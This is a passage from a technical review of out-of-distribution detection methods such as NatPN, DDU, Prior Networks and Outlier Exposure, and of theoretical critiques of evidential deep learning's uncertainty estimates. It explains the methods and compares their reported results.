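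Charpentier and colleagues also prove that NatPN's evidence tends to zero for almost every input as the input is multiplied by larger and larger factors. This happens because the feature vector moves further away, and a density that integrates to one and has a limited slope must fall to zero at great distances. The proof assumes a ReLU encoder whose features do not become redundant in any of its linear regions. The result is the opposite of Hein and colleagues' result for softmax confidence, but it too covers only very distant inputs.

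NatPN cannot detect differences in information that its encoder discards. The researchers give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape, which will probably miss a change of colour if its features contain no information about colour. They consider this reasonable, since such a change may not matter for the task. But a new class can also differ from the known ones in something the encoder discards.

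### Measuring distance in feature space

Other single networks also compare an input's features with those of the training data, without calculating evidence. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compare three of them:

- DUQ, by van Amersfoort and colleagues, stores a central point, or centroid, for each class. Its output for a class falls exponentially as the feature vector moves away from the centroid. The OOD score is high when even the nearest centroid is far away.
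- SNGP, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions become more uncertain far from the training points. The network averages the class probabilities over this uncertainty, and the entropy of the average is the OOD score.
- DDU, which Mukhoti and colleagues propose, trains an ordinary softmax classifier. Afterwards, it fits one Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class, using their mean and covariance. A low total density marks an input as OOD.

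DUQ cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. A digit halfway between a 0 and a 6 lies between two centroids and so seems far from both. DDU uses its density to identify unfamiliar inputs, then uses the softmax entropy to identify ambiguous ones among the rest.

All three try to make distances between feature vectors reflect distances between inputs. The usual requirement, called a bi-Lipschitz constraint, is

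K_L × d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(z₁, z₂) ≤ K_U × d(x₁, x₂)

for any two inputs x₁ and x₂ with feature vectors z₁ and z₂. If K_L is 0.5 and K_U is 2, two images at a distance of 10 must have feature vectors between 5 and 20 apart. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart, and the upper limit stops tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

DUQ uses a gradient penalty, which raises the loss when the features respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. SNGP and DDU use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can stretch distances. Spectral normalisation takes less computation than the penalty, but it limits how much a layer can shrink distances only in networks with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. If a layer multiplies distances by at most 0.5 before this addition, it multiplies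 them by between 0.5 and 1.5 after it. Over ten such layers, the guaranteed range widens to about 0.001 to 58, so the constraint can be loose in a deep network.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC on three OOD datasets. One of these, Tiny ImageNet, contains small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
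|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU, which uses a single network, did about as well as the ensemble, while DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax classifier on all three datasets. DDU's lead over softmax was smaller on CIFAR-100 than on house numbers. ImageNet-O is a harder test, made up of photographs that mislead ImageNet classifiers although they show none of the training classes. DDU's AUROC on it was only 0.59 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.51 for softmax entropy.

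### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

A classifier needs only the features that separate its training classes, so its encoder can discard everything else. Feature collapse occurs when the encoder gives an OOD input nearly the same feature vector as an in-distribution one. For example, if a digit encoder records closed loops and little else, the letter P may get the feature vector of a 9. Every score in this section depends only on the feature vector, so a better flow or distance measure cannot tell the two inputs apart.

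Feature collapse can affect even far-OOD inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on digits, many of them ambiguous, then tested them on pictures of clothing. In LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections, the feature densities of clothing and digits overlapped. They were clearly separate in a residual network with spectral normalisation.

PostNet's loss may even encourage collapse. Halving the spread of a class in each of six features multiplies its density by 2⁶ = 64, which gives its training examples more evidence and lowers the loss. The easiest way for the network to shrink a class is to ignore differences between its members, and an OOD input may differ from them in those same ways.

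The bi-Lipschitz constraint reduces the problem, but it depends on how one measures distance between inputs. Postels, Segu and colleagues point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) that a suitable measure is hard to choose for high-dimensional inputs. Spectral normalisation uses the ordinary straight-line distance between pixel values. By that measure, a letter I can be closer to a handwritten 1 than another 1 written slightly further left. The constraint then requires almost no difference between the features of the I and the 1, so it helps least with near-OOD inputs.

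Keeping more information about the input can also make the classifier worse. Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the constraint on NatPN and on DUE, another method with a Gaussian process as its last layer. The constraint reduced collapse, mostly because of the residual connections. It sometimes improved OOD detection on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on microscope images of tissue. It also lowered accuracy under changed conditions. A network trained on plain digits classified coloured digits less accurately when the constraint made it keep information about colour.

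Charpentier and colleagues also tried training the network to reconstruct the input from its features. Some features still collapsed completely, and the small gains on MNIST did not carry over to CIFAR-100.

Pretraining on more varied images led to better OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, NatPN's average OOD detection score was 0.77 after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 0.89 after pretraining on ImageNet. Without any pretraining it was 0.86, so pretraining on ImageNet raised the score by only 0.03. One of the five OOD datasets, STL-10, consists of images from ImageNet, so the pretrained encoder may have already been trained on some of the OOD images.

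### When density is a misleading score

Estimating density from the pixels themselves would avoid feature collapse, but unfamiliar images can receive higher density than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that density models trained on CIFAR-10, including the large normalising flow Glow, could rate images of house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10 images. A detector that flags low density would then accept the house numbers and reject many CIFAR-10 images.

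The density can be highest at a point that no typical example resembles. Suppose ID images follow a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image, and a standard deviation of 1 in each. The density is highest at the centre, but nearly all ID images lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it. If OOD images have the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5, they lie about 28 away. Almost every OOD image then has a higher density than almost every ID image, so a detector that treats low density as a sign of OOD has an AUROC close to 0.

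Charpentier and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to estimate density from a few features instead of pixels. The effect is much weaker with six features, but the density at the centre of a six-dimensional Gaussian is still about 20 times the density at a typical distance from it. An OOD input whose features lie at the centre of a class would get about 20 times as much evidence as an ordinary member of that class.

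Another difficulty is that adding features spreads the same probability over a much larger volume. For a class with 1,000 examples and a standard Gaussian density, the pseudo-count at the centre is 159 with two features and 4 with six. With 32 features, it is less than a billionth, so even the most typical member of the class has a vacuity of almost 1. PostNet did worse with 32 features than with six or ten. NatPN increases its certainty budget with the number of features, which corrects the size of the evidence but doesn't make the density estimate more accurate.

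Using very few features doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the encoder must discard more information. In the 2023 experiments, Charpentier and colleagues found that more features generally improved accuracy, but too many made training unstable and OOD detection worse. The best number depends on the data, and choosing it by detection performance would require OOD examples.

### Combining several density estimates

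Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, train several PostNets from different random starting points and form a credal set, which contains the networks' predicted probabilities and every weighted average of them. Suppose there are three classes, and one network gives an input 20 pseudo-counts for class 1 while another gives it none for any class. Their probabilities for class 1 are 0.91 and 0.33, and the wide gap indicates epistemic uncertainty.

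If both networks produce no evidence, they both predict 0.33 for every class. The gap between their predictions then disappears even though the input is entirely unfamiliar, so the method also checks the total uncertainty and leaves the input unclassified when it is too high. Caprio and colleagues report state-of-the-art OOD detection for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with house numbers among the OOD datasets.

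Several encoders can help with feature collapse if they discard different information, because one may separate an unfamiliar input that another confuses with a familiar one. But as with ordinary ensembles, the networks may all mistake a letter I for a 1. The method also requires a forward pass through each network, although Caprio and colleagues find that a small ensemble is enough and offer a variant with only one network.

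## Training with OOD examples, and the reasons for leaving them out

PostNet, NatPN and DDU learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution data alone. A more direct approach is to add OOD examples to the training set, with a loss that is lower when the network is uncertain about them. These examples, called auxiliary outliers, can be real images from another dataset or generated images. They often improve detection greatly, but how much depends on how well they represent the OOD inputs that the network later receives.

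### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, introduced a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters, much like an EDL network. The main difference is that its training includes outliers, and every training input has a target distribution:

- For an ID input, the target is a sharp Dirichlet distribution, with most of its probability close to the labelled class.
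- For an outlier, the target is the flat Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters are all 1.

The loss is the sum of two averages:

average of KL(sharp target ‖ network) over ID inputs + average of KL(flat target ‖ network) over outliers

In a later version with ten classes, the sharp target has a parameter of 101 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the others, which gives a strength of 110 and a vacuity of 0.09. The flat target has a strength of 10 and a vacuity of 1. By setting the sharp target, the researchers choose how much evidence a clear image should get, whereas standard EDL sets no upper limit.

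The second average needs samples of OOD inputs. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the true OOD distribution is unknown and can't be sampled, so they used substitutes. For digits, they generated images from a simple statistical model of MNIST, with extra variance to push them towards the edge of the training data. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 images. The table gives the AUROCs of the CIFAR-10 networks. The Prior Network's score is the entropy of its Dirichlet distribution, which is highest when the distribution is flat.

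| OOD test data | Softmax, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, new images | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.958 |
| House numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The Prior Network did best on every dataset, including three that supplied no training outliers. Its classification error was 8.5%, slightly higher than the softmax network's 8.0%.

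Malinin and Gales also tested the Prior Network on SEMEION, a dataset of handwritten digits without the blank border that surrounds MNIST digits. They counted these images as OOD, and the network's AUROC was 0.997, compared with 0.929 for softmax. But the images show the ten known digits, so a detector meant to find new classes should accept them. The network had apparently learned what MNIST images look like as well as what digits look like. A mail sorter that used this network might reject legible digits.

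### Why reversing the KL divergence helped

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. The original Prior Network loss uses the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ network), which is large if the network gives little probability to something likely under the target. The reverse divergence, KL(network ‖ target), is large if the network gives probability to something unlikely under the target. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, show that the forward divergence causes problems with ambiguous inputs.

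In the earlier example, a hurried loop is equally likely to mean 0 or 6. If the classifier has only those two classes, half of these loops have the target (101, 1) and the other half have (1, 101). With the forward divergence, the network has to cover both targets with one Dirichlet distribution, and the best fit has parameters of about (0.21, 0.21). Parameters below 1 concentrate the probability at the extremes, as if each loop were either certainly a 0 or certainly a 6. With the reverse divergence, the two targets combine into one with their average parameters, (51, 51). This gives a sharp distribution around equal probabilities, which is the correct result for an ambiguous digit.

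The choice affects OOD detection because the researchers use mutual information as the OOD score. This is the entropy of the average class probabilities under the Dirichlet distribution, minus the average entropy of the individual sets of class probabilities drawn from it. It is high when those draws are confident predictions of different classes.

| Input | Parameters | Strength | Mutual information |
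|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried loop, forward divergence | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Hurried loop, reverse divergence | (51, 51) | 102 | 0.005 |
| Outlier, flat target | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.19 |

A familiar but ambiguous loop gets a higher OOD score than an outlier under the forward divergence, but a score close to zero under the reverse divergence.

This probably explains an odd result in Malinin and Gales (2018). They added strong noise to the MNIST digits in both training and testing, which made the classes hard to tell apart, and used characters from other alphabets as OOD inputs. The Prior Network's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.223 with mutual information as the score, but only from 1.000 to 0.998 with the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. A Dirichlet distribution with parameters such as (0.21, 0.21) has high mutual information but low entropy, because it is far from flat. The AUROC of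 a softmax network, which cannot separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, fell from 0.988 to 0.584.

Reversing the divergence also made the network a better classifier. On CIFAR-10, its error fell from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network. The 2018 version needed an extra cross-entropy loss to classify these images well. The AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.957 on LSUN, where an ensemble of five reached 0.932, and from 0.924 to 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet, where the ensemble reached 0.903.

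The new loss is also close to losses that use no outliers. For an ID input with 100 units of target evidence, it equals, up to a constant, the sum of 100 times EDL's expected cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. PostNet's loss has the same two terms but gives the KL divergence a much smaller weight. Prior Networks therefore differ from OOD-free evidential classifiers mainly in that they train on outliers.

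### Outlier Exposure

Outliers can also improve an ordinary softmax classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the usual cross-entropy loss for ID inputs and add a second term for outliers:

λ × average of −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ over outliers

The loss term for outliers is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With three classes, probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give a loss of 3.08 before multiplying by λ, and equal probabilities give 1.10. For images, the researchers set λ to 0.5 and usually trained an existing classifier for ten more epochs. The lower an input's highest class probability, the higher its OOD score.

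They used large and varied sets of outliers: 80 Million Tiny Images (collected from the web) for classifiers of small images, ImageNet-22K for larger photographs, and sentences from Wikipedia for text. Each AUROC in the table is an average over several OOD datasets that were not part of the outliers.

| ID data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
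| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews (text) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

These are large gains for a short period of extra training, but CIFAR-100 remained difficult. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the detector had to flag 38.5% of the ID images as OOD, down from 62.7%.

Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give outliers nearly equal probabilities for all classes, which is also the correct output for an ambiguous ID input. Prior Networks were designed to avoid this problem.

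### Generated outliers

A generator can supply outliers when no suitable second dataset exists. In their simplest attempt, Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected other OOD inputs no better than before.

They report that Lee and colleagues had more success with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues trained theirs to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary and trained the classifier to have low confidence in them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that real, varied images worked better than these synthetic ones.

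Sensoy and colleagues added generated outliers to evidential learning in 2020. Davies, Roig Vilamala and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, describe how the method makes an outlier from a training image:

1. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, turns the image into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network sets how much random noise to add to each number.
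3. The autoencoder turns the altered numbers back into an image.

The second network is trained to alter the numbers so that they are hard to tell from those of real images, but the reconstructed image is easy to tell from a real one. This should produce images that are close to the training data without belonging to it. The classifier then learns, for each class, how much more common an input is in that class than among the outliers, and derives the Dirichlet parameters from this ratio. Another evidential network, from 2021, used a Wasserstein GAN to generate its outliers.

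Generators save the work of collecting a second dataset, but they cover a limited range of inputs. An autoencoder trained on digits mostly produces images that resemble digits, so its outliers may help the network detect malformed digits but do little to help it detect photographs. Training on generated outliers still counts as training with OOD examples, because the generator's design determines which unfamiliar inputs the network learns from.

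### Why some researchers leave outliers out

There is no obvious way to draw a representative sample of possible OOD inputs. For a mail sorter, last month's digits are a natural sample of ID inputs, but the OOD inputs include letters, stains, stickers, scanner faults and anything else that might appear. Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, illustrates the ideal set of OOD training examples with points on a plane, where the outliers closely surround the training data. Zhao and colleagues' outliers covered only one side of their data, which left vacuity too low elsewhere. Surrounding the data is much harder for images. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image could be either too high or too low, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations to cover.

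A network may also learn to recognise only the outliers it was given. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a standard result about a classifier trained to separate ID inputs from outliers. With equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier satisfies

P(outlier | x) / P(ID | x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

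where p_out and p_in are the densities of the outliers and the ID inputs. If a feature vector is 50 times as common among the outliers, the odds that it belongs to an outlier are 50 to 1. But if it is practically absent from both sets, the training data hardly constrain the output. The classifier may treat such an input as familiar, even though it resembles nothing in the training set.

Collecting outliers takes work, especially because they must not overlap with the ID data. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images in 80 Million Tiny Images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. This does not remove other photographs of the same kinds of object, so a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with these outliers may have learned to be uncertain about some cats and ships. Corbière adds that suitable outliers may be easy to find for some academic datasets but harder for real applications.

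Training with outliers can make test results look better than they should. Malinin and Gales trained a classifier of house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and measured an AUROC of 0.999 for detecting new CIFAR-10 images, which they call unsurprising. The problem is harder to notice when the training and test outliers come from datasets with different names but similar contents. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet both contain small photographs of everyday objects, so a network trained with one as outliers has an advantage when tested on the other. Its result there is weak evidence of how well it would detect something unlike either dataset, such as an X-ray.

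### How much the choice of outliers matters

Corbière tested this by training VGG-16 image networks on CIFAR-10 as the ID data, changing only the outlier dataset. Training used the reverse KL divergence, with a sharp target for ID images and a flat one for outliers. The table gives the AUROC for mutual information with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD test data.

| Outliers in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
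| None | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.926 |
| LSUN | 0.829 |
| House numbers | 0.785 |

Using CIFAR-100 as the training outliers improved detection a great deal, LSUN helped slightly, and house numbers made detection worse than using no outliers. Only CIFAR-100 reliably made the network output a low Dirichlet strength for the unfamiliar Tiny ImageNet images. Corbière suggests that CIFAR-100 worked well because it was collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. When outliers share the style of the ID images, the network has to use content to tell them apart, whereas a house number differs from a photograph of a dog in many ways that are easier to detect. CIFAR-100 also resembles the test data, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

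The drop with house numbers is small, at 0.021, and comes from one combination of datasets. A larger failure appears in the 2019 experiments by Malinin and Gales, who trained a Prior Network on CIFAR-100 with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers and compared it with an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

| OOD test data | Ensemble | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.789 | 0.848 |
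| CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

The same network detected LSUN images as OOD perfectly but did only slightly better than chance on CIFAR-10. Someone who tested it only on LSUN would conclude that it detects OOD inputs reliably. Malinin and Gales attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the classifier's limited accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the choice of training outliers, not to the loss. They expect training on outliers that contrast better with the ID data to help.

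A better uncertainty score can sometimes improve detection more than training with poorly chosen outliers. Corbière proposes KLoS, the KL divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and a sharp one for the predicted class. KLoS is high when there is little evidence or when the evidence is divided between classes. With no outliers in training, KLoS reached an AUROC of 0.854 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.829 for mutual information after training with LSUN outliers. Mutual information reached 0.926 after training with CIFAR-100 outliers, so well-chosen outliers can help more than a better score.

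### How outliers change uncertainty on familiar inputs

Training with outliers also changes what low evidence means for ID inputs. Davies and colleagues trained 90 EDL versions of LeNet on MNIST and compared each digit's uncertainty with its recall, the share of its test images that the network classifies correctly. They repeated the experiment with Prior Networks, using handwritten letters as outliers, and with Sensoy and colleagues' generated outliers.

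The correlation between recall and uncertainty was −0.998 for EDL, so uncertainty rose almost perfectly linearly as recall fell from digit to digit. The correlation was −0.49 with generated outliers and −0.40 for Prior Networks. Rank correlations differed less, at −0.85 for EDL and −0.43 for each of the others. The link between uncertainty and recall was therefore weaker after training with outliers, but it did not disappear.

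Davies and colleagues consider the weaker link an advantage. They argue that EDL's penalty on misleading evidence removes evidence wherever classes overlap, so its total evidence partly measures aleatoric uncertainty. In a classifier of film reviews, the Dirichlet strength alone distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 94% accuracy, as high as the full model's. For a Prior Network trained with book reviews as outliers, the strength alone gave only 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A measure of unfamiliarity should not depend so strongly on whether a review is positive.

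The link is useful for failure detection, however, because an operator who wants to refer likely mistakes to a person may prefer a score that rises for the digits the network often confuses. A network trained with outliers can use another score for this, such as the top probability. In their 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales used the top probability to separate wrong predictions from correct ones, and training with outliers barely affected the result: the AUROC was 0.922 for the Prior Network and 0.924 for the softmax network.

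### Whether training on some outliers helps with others

The main reply to these objections is that a network does not need to train on every kind of OOD input. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a network trained on varied outliers learns general signs of unfamiliarity, which carry over to new kinds of input. They trained a classifier of house numbers with natural photographs as outliers, and it could then detect emojis and street-sign letters as OOD. Letters look much more like house numbers than like the photographs, so this is a case of transfer. They also measured the gains on all five image tasks with OOD datasets kept separate from the training outliers.

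These results are compatible with Corbière's. The house-number images show only ten kinds of object in similar settings, while 80 Million Tiny Images contains a huge variety. But variety does not guarantee transfer. With Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes as outliers, the CIFAR-100 network still had an AUROC of 0.578 on CIFAR-10. Transfer seems least reliable for near-OOD inputs, where the network has to learn a small difference in content from the outliers.

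Hölle and colleagues provide a recent example from driving, where the detector must identify which pixels belong to unknown objects. The ID data are Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with labelled objects. To make outliers, they cut objects from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, and pasted them into the street scenes at random sizes and positions. They chose objects from classes that do not occur in Cityscapes. They then trained a small evidential classifier to distinguish the features of pasted objects from those of known ones.

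The two classes are "known" and "unknown", and the OOD score is the ratio of their Dirichlet parameters, α_unknown/α_known. If a road pixel gets 99 units of evidence for "known" and none for "unknown", its score is (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. A pixel from an object that resembles neither the street scenes nor the pasted objects should ideally get no evidence for either class, which gives a score of 1. That is lower than a pasted object's score but much higher than the road pixel's, so a suitable threshold would still catch it.

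The researchers compared this classifier with an ordinary one trained on the same features and outliers. The false-positive rate is the share of known pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unknown ones.

| Test data | Ordinary classifier | Evidential classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles such as boxes and pallets (Lost and Found) | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| Average of five road-scene datasets | 4.4% | 2.5% |

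The evidential classifier was better on all five datasets. The improvement was largest on the Lost and Found obstacles, which differ considerably from the pasted COCO objects. This supports the claim that training on one kind of outlier can help a network detect another, and that treating uncertainty better improves this transfer.

Hölle and colleagues also report the lowest average false-positive rate among recent methods, but the averages cover different datasets. UNO, which trains on more street scenes and more varied outliers, has results for only four of the five. On those four, UNO averages 2.4% and their method averages 2.8%. More varied outliers may therefore help as much as the evidential loss, although UNO differs in other ways too.

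### How OOD data enters methods that claim to avoid it

A method that trains without OOD data may still use it for tuning, as with the loss weights of Yu and colleagues' evidence head. Methods that perturb their inputs often do this too. ODIN and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from each class, both change an image slightly before scoring it. This raises the network's confidence, often more for ID images than for OOD ones. Corbière points out that the original studies tuned the size of this change on the OOD data used for testing.

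The best size for the change can vary between OOD datasets. In Corbière's CIFAR-10 experiments, a suitable change improved the detection of house numbers, but any change made detection worse on LSUN, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10. A detector tuned on house numbers would therefore look better when tested on them and do worse on the other three. The change also made it harder to detect the classifier's own mistakes.

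Using separate validation data makes tuning fairer but still requires OOD examples. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using OOD datasets reserved for this purpose, and they criticise earlier work that tuned settings for each test distribution. Needing these datasets is consistent with the aims of their method, which openly uses outliers. A method presented as OOD-free loses part of its advantage if it needs the same kind of validation set, because someone still has to decide which OOD inputs to collect.

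Design choices, like numerical settings, can depend on OOD data. Hölle and colleagues compared features from six layers of their image network on a validation set that contains unknown objects. Layers 16 and 21 worked best, while early layers and the last one did worse, and the final method uses layer 21. A method trained without OOD examples would still have used OOD data if its layer, number of features or OOD score were chosen this way.

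Pretraining is harder to account for because the data can be very broad. Hölle and colleagues take their features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels on a varied collection of images. DINOv2 may already have learned to represent boxes, animals and many other objects that the street-scene classifier treats as unknown. Both classifiers in their comparison use these features, so pretraining may explain much of why both did well, but not why the evidential one did better. The same doubt applies to NatPN's results after pretraining on ImageNet.

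Broad pretraining is a reasonable way to get better features for someone who only wants a working detector. But to test whether a network can recognise unfamiliar inputs after training on ID data alone, researchers would have to train the whole network from scratch on that data and fix every setting before using any OOD inputs.

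## What the reported uncertainty means in theory

A detector only has to rank inputs, but proponents of evidential methods also present vacuity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gao and colleagues note that researchers often use the two terms as synonyms. Theoretical studies since 2022 dispute that vacuity measures epistemic uncertainty, because the usual training losses set the amount of evidence in ways that have little to do with how much data the network has learned from. Other results concern inputs unlike the training data, where the loss does not depend on the network's output at all.

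### What a faithful measure would have to do

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) sets two requirements for a network that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. The average uncertainty should fall as the training set grows. With unlimited data, the distribution should shrink to a single point, because the network would then know the class probabilities exactly. That point need not be a confident prediction. If a hastily handwritten loop means 0 half the time and 6 the other half, the network would give each digit a probability of 0.5.

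These requirements describe how the uncertainty should change, but not how large it should be for a given training set. Bengs and colleagues think that no "ground truth" exists for its size, since epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose a practical standard, which they call the reference distribution. Suppose someone could collect many new training sets of the same size and train an ordinary network on each. The reference distribution for an input is the spread of these networks' predictions. If their probabilities that the loop is a "0" range from 0.45 to 0.55, an evidential network trained on one such set should output a Dirichlet distribution about that wide.

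Jürgens and colleagues do not treat the reference distribution as the true uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser. It also cannot be computed for most real tasks, which have only one training set. But it can be computed in simulations to check whether an evidential network comes close to it.

### Why single labels do not reveal the spread

One box holds only fair coins, and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone picks a box, draws coins from it and tosses each coin once. Heads comes up half the time with either box, so no number of these tosses can reveal which box was picked.

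Training labels are like these tosses. An image usually has one label, and the probability of that label depends only on the average of the distribution over class probabilities, not on its spread. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), also by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, argues that virtually no scoring rule for such distributions is proper when the score depends only on the observed label. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The logarithmic score is proper for ordinary probabilities, so someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70% does best by reporting 70%.

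This problem affects the two common classification losses differently. The table shows the average value of each loss, without any penalty on evidence, for an input whose label is class 1 in 90% of cases and class 2 in the other 10%.

| Dirichlet parameters | Vacuity | Marginal likelihood | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.383 |
| (90, 10) | 0.02 | 0.325 | 0.330 |
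| (900, 100) | 0.002 | 0.325 | 0.326 |

The marginal-likelihood loss is the same in every row, so it does not determine the amount of evidence. The expected cross-entropy keeps falling as the evidence grows, so minimizing it pushes the evidence toward infinity, even if the network has only a few training examples. Jürgens and colleagues prove both results in general form.

They also show this in a simulation with one input variable and two classes. The training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 varied between 0.5 and 0.9. To estimate the reference distribution, they trained ordinary networks on 100 fresh training sets. They trained 40 evidential networks on one set of 1,000 examples, each from a different random starting point. With the marginal-likelihood loss, the Dirichlet parameters differed widely between the 40 runs. With the expected cross-entropy, the parameters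 were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

Penalizing evidence reduced both problems but did not bring the networks close to the reference distribution. The mismatch was especially large between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. Varying the penalty weight between 0.001 and 0.5 made little difference to this pattern. Jürgens and colleagues compare the penalty to a budget, because its weight determines how much uncertainty the network can spread over the training examples, whether or not that amount matches the reference distribution.

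### The fixed amount of evidence

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, work out exactly which Dirichlet distribution a common loss favours. This loss is the expected cross-entropy plus a weight λ times the KL divergence from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. PostNet and NatPN use an equivalent loss, and so do Prior Networks for their ID inputs. Let ηₖ be the true probability of class k for some input. The average loss for that input is

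average of −Σₖ ηₖ log pₖ + λ × KL(network ‖ uniform)

where the average is over class probabilities p from the network's Dirichlet distribution. Dividing the loss by λ and combining the terms gives, up to a constant, a single KL divergence. It compares the network's distribution with one whose density is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(ηₖ/λ). That is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

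αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ

The loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly these parameters. Shen and colleagues write this target as Dirichlet(α₀ + νη(x)), where α₀ is usually 1 for every class and ν = 1/λ.

With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the target Dirichlet parameters for a clear image are 101 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. The Dirichlet strength is 110 and the vacuity is 10/110, or about 0.09. For a loop that is equally likely to be a 0 or a 6, the target has two parameters of 51 and eight of 1, which again gives a strength of 110. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so a network that reached the lowest possible loss would report a vacuity of about 0.09 for every familiar input, whether it had learned from ten thousand images or ten million.

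If all N training examples had the same input, setting λ to 1/N would add one unit of evidence for each label, which is the standard Bayesian update from a uniform prior. But real training images differ, and a single λ gives them all the same total evidence even though some have many similar images in the training set and others have few.

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on image sets of different sizes. Accuracy on new images rose with more data, but epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, stayed almost constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty was also unreliable, because it changed with λ. For a clear image with ten classes, the target distribution implies an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.43 at λ = 0.01 and 0.009 at λ = 0.0001, although the correct value is zero.

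With this theorem, Shen and colleagues also correct part of the earlier work by Bengs and colleagues, who had claimed that too large a penalty weight breaks their second requirement and too small a weight breaks the first. Shen and colleagues found that the earlier proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0, when it is minus infinity. (A uniform distribution on an interval of width w has entropy log w, which falls without limit as w approaches 0.) After this correction, the claim about small weights fails and the claim about large weights becomes stronger, because any weight above zero stops the distribution from shrinking to a point.

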